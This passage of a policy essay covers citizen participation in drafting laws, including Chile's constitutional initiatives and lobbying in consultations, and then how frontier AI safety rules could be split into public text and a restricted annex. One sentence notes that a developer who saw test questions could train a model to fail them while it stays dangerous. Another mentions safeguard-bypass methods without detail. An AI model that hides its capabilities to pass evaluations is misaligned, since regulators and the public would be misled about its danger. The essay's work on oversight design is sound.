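The 155 elected members of Chile's Constitutional Convention drafted a constitution between July 2021 and July 2022. The Convention's rules let people propose articles and collect signatures online, using the state's digital identity system. The Convention had to debate and vote on any proposal that gathered 15,000 signatures from at least four regions, as if a member had proposed it (Soto Barrientos, Suárez and Alemparte, 2025, *The Citizen Initiative in Chile’s constitution-making (2021–2023)*). This duty was stronger than any in the table, except perhaps the American one.

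Just over a million people signed at least one initiative. Of the 6,105 submitted, the organisers published 2,496, and 78 reached the signature threshold. The Convention's participation office reported that the draft included 23 of these in full and 46 in part, and left out nine.

That rate is much higher than Iceland's, where 9.3% of proposals changed the text, but the Icelandic figure counts every proposal from a citizen. As a share of all 6,105 submissions, Chile's rate is about 1%. The office also wrote its report while the Convention was still editing the draft, and counted an initiative as partly included if the draft contained some of its content. The Convention's commissions rejected 41 of the 83 initiatives they examined, a total that counts some initiatives more than once. Many initiatives arrived after commission members had agreed on most of their own text.

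The number of signatures did not decide which initiatives succeeded. The draft included a right to housing from an initiative with 21,896 signatures, but a commission rejected "Not with My Money", which had 60,852 and would have kept workers' pension savings out of the state's hands. Most members evidently preferred a system based on solidarity. This fits the explanation of uptake only loosely, because the obstacle seems to have been the drafters' own convictions rather than pressure from a powerful group.

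In September 2022, 62% of Chilean voters rejected the draft constitution. Who controlled the step after drafting explains little about this result, because voters controlled it and the draft's allies in office could only campaign. That explanation applies when ministries or parliaments decide what happens to a draft, so France is a fairer test of it than Chile.

The rejection of the pension initiative angered many Chileans, but it may not explain why the Convention's draft failed. In a second attempt in 2023, experts wrote the first draft, political parties had a larger role, and citizens could propose amendments if they gathered 10,000 signatures. Thirty-one amendments qualified, and the new text included at least some content from 22 of them. It also contained the main points of "Not with My Money". Voters rejected that constitution too, in December. The second attempt also weakens Hudson's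 suggestion about Iceland that a draft fails because parties had no part in it.

### Where organised interests gained influence

Organised interests often give drafters their views before the public sees a text. AI companies met the EU's drafters before the first version of the Code, and the nuclear industry saw drafts of the US security requirements in private. Later public comments could not undo this influence, because they responded to a text that those contacts had helped to shape. Outsiders learned of the meetings and the private sharing of drafts from official disclosures.

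Control of evidence is harder to see. While the French government was deciding on the informational commons, CSPLA, an advisory council on copyright where rights holders have seats, was studying what the article would mean for copyright (CSPLA, 2015). The study was on the agenda for its November 3 meeting, two days before the meeting at the prime minister's office. This does not prove that the study caused the withdrawal. CNNum supported the commons, so the government also had expert advice in favor, and CSPLA noted that the article responded to several earlier official reports. AI companies are in a stronger position because they often hold the only test results on their own models, and publishing a draft does not change that.

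The open stage favours organisations too. In Chile's second attempt, representatives of organisations submitted 21% of the initiatives but 93.5% of those that passed the signature threshold. Espinoza Chacoff (2025) interviewed ten leading participants in the first attempt and found that economic influence, collective organisation, publicity and political influence had helped initiatives succeed. This is not capture in itself, because the organisers included animal-welfare groups and a committee supporting firefighters. But signatures do not show who paid for a campaign. Finland's requirement to declare large contributions addresses this better than publishing the proposals does.

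Yann Bonnet, who ran the staff of France's CNNum, told Laurent and colleagues that he distrusted the votes because a lobby could email a large number of people. He still thought it worthwhile to have lobbyists argue in public, where anyone could answer them. Col (2015) likewise credited the consultation with bringing many pressure groups' arguments into the open. The consultation exposed lobbying at this stage, at least when lobbyists used their own names. But accounts registered as citizens made 95% of the contributions, and nobody can tell how many of those accounts belonged to people whose employers had an interest in the bill.

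The last point of entry is after the public stage has closed. Brazil's cultural industries, led by the media company Globo, won the Marco Civil's exemption for copyright while the bill was in Congress. By March 2014 some activists were calling the bill the telecom companies' bill of rights, according to the LSE Media Policy Project (2014). Souza and Viola (2015) thought that public pressure on deputies had saved its main provisions. Hoskins (2021) argued in a dissertation that the law never confronted concentrated corporate power. They disagree partly about what to compare the law with. The public kept most of what it had won in the 2010 draft, but that draft had never tried to limit the size or power of internet companies.

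Openness did not prevent late lobbying in Brazil or France, but it let anyone compare the new text with the old one and see what had been removed. That was impossible with Brazil's copyright bill, because the government had not shown the final version even to the researchers and campaigners who had worked on it. EU participants were in a similar position during the four months before the final Code appeared.

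It is less clear whether openness moved lobbying into private meetings. Lobbyists in these cases did go to ministers and deputies after the public had commented, but they would surely have done so without a consultation, and no case includes a comparison that could show a shift. The American nuclear and encryption cases suggest instead that influence stayed in places the public had never been able to see.

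### Limits of the comparison

Ten cases are too few to separate seven explanations, particularly when some cases share a government or a decade, and two more tests help little. The cases are also famous, because people mostly write about consultations that produced a law or failed dramatically. Many others probably drew a few dozen comments and disappeared, like the bills that a California legislator put online in 2014 and 2015. If most of those also had a powerful sponsor, control of the next step would look much less important.

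Judging whether a sponsor wanted a law enough is partly guesswork once the outcome is known. Many of the best accounts, including accounts of the Marco Civil, vTaiwan and the Finnish traffic law, also come from people who helped run the processes.

Most of the subjects, from pensions to taxis, were familiar to the public, and even the Marco Civil dealt with an internet that its commenters used every day. The good contributions in these cases may therefore be weak evidence of what the public could add to rules on testing frontier models. The Code of Practice is the only completed process in the table that dealt with such rules, and outsiders cannot trace which comments affected it.

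## Dividing frontier AI rules into public and restricted parts

Some of the information behind a frontier AI rule is too dangerous to publish, but most of the decisions in the rule do not depend on it. Suppose a law requires developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and to protect the model's weights from theft. The table sorts the decisions in this law by who could make them and what the public could read.

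| Who decides, and what the public sees | Testing for help with biological weapons | Protecting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate; the full text is public | How much harm counts, which companies the law covers, who runs the tests, what companies publish, penalties | Which kinds of thief a company must keep out, which companies the law covers, who inspects, penalties |
| Expert drafters; the text and their reasons are public | What makes a test valid, how hard testers must try, how wide the safety margin is | Levels of protection, and how inspectors check them |
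| Authorised people only; the text is in a restricted annex | Test questions, detailed results, known ways round a model's safeguards | Security layouts, results of break-in tests, weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet |

The test questions need to stay secret because they could show a novice which steps in making a weapon are hard, and because a developer that had seen them could train a model to fail them without making it any less dangerous. Neither risk applies to the testing method, so drafters can publish a requirement that testers compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine.

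### Decisions for the public

California's threshold for a catastrophe, 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, determines what companies must assess and report. Anthropic's draft bill used the same figures to determine when the government could block a model, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A voter who knows no virology might reasonably want different figures for the two purposes. Writing a report about a risk takes little work, so the law could require one for a much smaller disaster, while blocking a model takes it away from everyone who would have used it.

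The public can also judge which companies the rules should cover. California and New York put duties only on developers, but SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would also have covered companies that provide computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. This matters for the theft of model weights, which a developer may keep in another company's data centre.

Recent proposals differ on who should test AI systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals in Congress in early December. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before each release. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of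 the FRONTIER Act would have. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), a model bill that the campaign group Future of Life Institute published on December 4, would require independent testing and ban the most dangerous systems.

Penalties vary widely too. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. California's $1 million limit does not increase with the number of days. A company that skipped the weapons test for 30 days could therefore owe up to $30 million under the federal bill, but perhaps only $1 million in California. That $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the state's heaviest duties.

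### What the experts would have to write

The public can decide that developers must test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, but no agreed method for those tests exists. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made this point about OpenAI's proposals for a federal law. OpenAI wanted CAISI, the government's testing body, to develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. The institute worried that Congress would override state laws at once and then wait years for methods, leaving no working rules in the meantime. Keeping stronger state laws, as the December bills do, removes most of that danger.

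Drafters can hardly avoid working with the AI companies, which have the models and many of the people who know how to test them. But drafters can publish the reasons for their decisions. If a company persuades them that a kind of test is unreliable, outsiders should be able to read the argument and respond to it.

Companies that write this part themselves tend to leave it vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and they measure what companies wrote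 rather than what they did.

Security concerns don't justify this kind of vagueness, because a company can state what probability of a mass-casualty attack it would accept without revealing anything about pathogens. It can also explain why it changed a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. California now requires large developers to update their frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs.

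### Where current rules draw the line

California requires publication by default but allows exceptions. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a large developer must publish its risk summaries, the results of the assessments, and whether outside evaluators took part. It may redact passages to protect security or trade secrets if it explains why, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm. An investigator could therefore check later whether the developer's reason for a redaction was honest. However, the law does not require the developer to send the unredacted text to the state, and the trade secret exception lets a company hide passages for purely commercial reasons.

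The right to redact covers only published documents, according to Martinez, who worries about developers that have promised business partners confidentiality. It does not cover what developers report to the state, such as incidents and the risks of models they use internally. State officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). California therefore already has a restricted part with a defined set of readers, but it mostly contains reports of things that have gone wrong, not the tests meant to prevent them. *Trust but Verify* lists the still unsettled question of how detailed the published frameworks must be among the choices that will shape the law for years.

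The EU's Code of Practice gives the AI Office the full documents and has companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary of a model report if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. As a result, the European regulator sees more than California's does, but the public can probably read more under California's rules. A law could easily combine the better parts of both by giving the regulator the full text and everyone else a redacted version.

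The White House has kept even the general criteria secret. It reviews new models before companies release them widely, but it has shared only high-level details of the process, and only with a handful of technology companies, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria". The group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led an open letter asking for the parameters, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in early October that the framework was still secret and that Democrats were demanding answers. The government may have good reasons to hide its test questions,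 but its reasons for hiding which harms justify stopping a model are much less clear, especially when some companies know more about the process than others.

### Hazard levels for AI

One way to connect the public and restricted parts is to sort models into published hazard levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, takes the idea from nuclear facilities and laboratories. The Department of Energy categorizes its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels, from ordinary teaching laboratories to sealed ones where staff use protective suits or cabinets to handle the deadliest microbes. Anyone can read what each level requires, but a laboratory does not publish its security plan.

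Under the proposal, NIST would work with the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to write AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to their facilities and models.

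The public text of the biological weapons rule might place any model that gives a novice substantial help at the third level, and require its developer to protect its weights even from foreign intelligence services. The restricted annex would contain the questions that testers use to place a model at that level. The public could then know a model's level, and what its developer must do as a result, without seeing the evidence.

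The comparison with pathogens is imperfect because scientists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they bring it into a laboratory, and the danger seldom changes much while it is there. A model's abilities only become clear in testing, and they can grow after release when people get around its safeguards or connect it to new tools, so testers would have to reassess each model regularly. The proposal also leaves government agencies to set the levels and does not mention public comment, although deciding how much danger belongs at the top level is partly a value judgement.

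### Open call, citizens' panel or expert chairs

An open call is the easiest way to find out what drafters have missed. A hospital engineer might notice that a draft rule doesn't cover warning hospitals when someone steals a model. But because respondents choose to take part, an open call is a poor way to learn how much risk the public would accept.

A citizens' panel, with members chosen by lot, is better suited to that question. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab did something similar in November 2025 with companies including Meta, bringing together about 500 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The lab gives participants balanced briefing materials, has them talk in small groups and question experts, and polls them before and after. The participants in 2025 were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or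 financial matters, where they wanted stronger privacy protection and the chance to approve an agent's actions beforehand.

A drafter could use answers like these, because they show where ordinary people want a safeguard and leave its design to engineers. But the forum dealt with everyday products, and people who can picture an agent paying the wrong bill may find it harder to judge a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic. Companies were also free to ignore the results. In early 2024, Belgium's government held a more official panel on AI, in which 60 residents chosen by lot met over three weekends and gave recommendations to ministers, but it had no power to decide anything either.

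Independent expert chairs wrote the EU's Code, and some evidence suggests the public would accept this approach. Prović cites surveys in which 82% of US voters said technology executives cannot regulate themselves, and 63% thought government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough. Most wanted universities, ethicists and civil society to help set standards. Chairs can handle technical comments better than a panel could, but they also make value judgements, as when the EU's drafters took mass discrimination off the list of risks that every company must assess.

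The three methods could be combined. A panel could recommend how much harm and risk the law should tolerate, the chairs could write the text, and anyone could comment on it. The chairs would need to say publicly where they had departed from the panel's recommendations, which would otherwise be as easy to ignore as Stanford's.

### Capture inside the annex

Companies could more easily weaken a rule in a restricted annex, because few others can see it. The public text might require a strict test while the annex contained questions so obscure that no model could answer them, so every model would look safe. Similarly, the nuclear industry saw and criticised restricted drafts, and the public learned of this only through government auditors.

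Independent reviewers with security clearance could do the same job for AI by reading both parts and reporting publicly on whether the annex carries out the rule. The July FRONTIER Act would have given licensed verifiers access to unredacted material, but the developer would choose and hire them. Federal examiners would not have that conflict of interest, though after years in the same company they might start to see things its way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors between plants partly for this reason. A government could also refuse clearance to a critic, so an auditor that answers to the legislature, such as the GAO in the nuclear case, would be a safer choice to pick the reviewers than the agency that writes the rule.

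Officials can also publish a record of their contacts with companies without revealing anything sensitive. The Federal Communications Commission generally requires people who lobby its staff about a pending rule to file a summary of the conversation for the public record. A similar log for the annex could list the date, the company, the subject, and whether the text changed afterwards. The minutes of the EU's provider workshops gave less information than this.

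When officials refuse to publish a passage, they should say why, and separate security reasons from commercial ones. In lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, US courts often make an agency list the documents it is withholding and justify each refusal, so Protect Democracy may get at least a list and reasons from its case. A detailed explanation can itself be revealing, as the NSA's list of encryption methods was. For the most sensitive passages, officials might have to give the full reasons only to the reviewers.

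Secrecy should also have a time limit. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Weaknesses in how a company protects its model weights could become public on similar terms once the company had fixed them. Information about pathogens may stay dangerous for decades, so its expiry date should require officials to justify keeping it secret rather than trigger automatic release.

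Even a cleared reviewer sees only what the company provides, so the rule would also need to protect employees who report that something is false or missing. Prović notes that earlier drafts of the EU Code included whistleblower protections, but the final text only refers to an existing EU directive. That directive probably does not cover staff in the United States, where many of the largest developers' employees who would know about such problems work.

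### Is open drafting too slow?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) during a process that lasts *m* months.

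| Process | Length | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from discussion draft to bill | 7 weeks | 1.4 times |
| Belgian citizens' panel | About 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Iceland's constitutional council | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| SB 53, from California's draft report to signature | About 6 months | 3.2 times |
| AI hazard levels, as proposed | 6 months | 3.2 times |
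| Marco Civil, both rounds of comments | 7 months | 3.9 times |
| EU Code of Practice | 11 months | 8.3 times |
| US nuclear security rule, from proposal to final text | 16 months | 22 times |
| SAFE AI Act, delay before most measures apply | 18 months | 32 times |

Most of these processes took place when models were improving more slowly, or before such models existed, so the last column shows how much models would improve during a process of the same length now. METR reports that public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours. At the current rate of improvement, that would rise to about 224 hours, or more than five working weeks, after eleven months. However, METR mostly tests software work, and a model that can do five-week programming tasks is not necessarily eight times better at helping someone make a weapon.

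Slow drafting is a serious problem for some parts of the rule and a minor one for others. Deciding how much harm counts, such as fifty deaths, can take a few months because the answer will still hold in two years. Test methods go out of date much faster, and a test is useless if every new model passes it or every new model fails it. Prović recommends that the AI Office set a regular timetable for updating the Code's technical provisions. Officials could revise the test questions in the annex at any time, with cleared reviewers checking the changes.

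A government can also act first and consult later, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its security requirements. The SAFE AI Act would similarly let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Drafting the bill more quickly or secretly would not shorten the delay, which would come after Congress had passed the law. Emergency rules tend to outlast the emergency, but an early expiry date would give officials a reason to start the public process promptly.

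### When contributors post something dangerous

A well-meaning contributor might post a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, or explain exactly why a test question is too easy. Deleting the post an hour later would not help much if others had already copied it, so officials would have to read submissions before publishing them.

Drafters can reduce the risk of people posting sensitive information by choosing their questions carefully. "Should independent experts test every model?" invites opinions, while "What should a model refuse to explain?" could draw sensitive examples. People with sensitive evidence would need a separate, secure channel, and the public form should direct them to it before they start typing. US agencies already let companies send a confidential version of a comment alongside a public one.

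Software could sort ordinary submissions quickly, but trained people would have to judge the doubtful ones, because a harmless complaint about a safety test may use the same words as a dangerous one. Several posts that are harmless separately could also be dangerous together, and a screener who reads them one at a time would miss this.

Screening also gives officials an excuse to bury criticism. To prevent this, they could publish the safe part of each comment, tell the contributor what they removed, and let a cleared reviewer hear appeals. They should also publish how many submissions they withheld and the general reasons. If screeners withheld 300 of 1,000 comments on the biological weapons rule, the reviewer would have reason to check all 300.
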